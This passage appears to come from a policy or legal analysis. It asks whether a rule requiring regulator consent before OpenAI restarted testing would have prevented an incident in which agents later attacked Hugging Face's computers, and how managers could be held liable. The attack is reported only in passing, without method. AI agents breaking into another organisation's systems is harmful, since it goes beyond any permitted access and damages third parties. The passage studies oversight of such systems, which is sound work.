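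Requiring consent to restart testing could have mattered most. OpenAI resumed testing on July 7, a day before a 72-hour report would have been due, so a reporting deadline would not have stopped the restart. A consent requirement would have kept the tests closed until the authority agreed, and if they had still been closed on July 11, agents could hardly have used them to attack Hugging Face. But officials might have examined OpenAI's repairs, found them reasonable and agreed within a day.

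If they had agreed and the attack had followed anyway, OpenAI would have had a good defense against punishment, and investigators would have had to examine the authority's decision too. If a manager had restarted the tests without consent, prosecutors could have charged the manager with defying the order. They would have only needed to prove that the manager knew about the order and ran the tests regardless, not that anyone at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.
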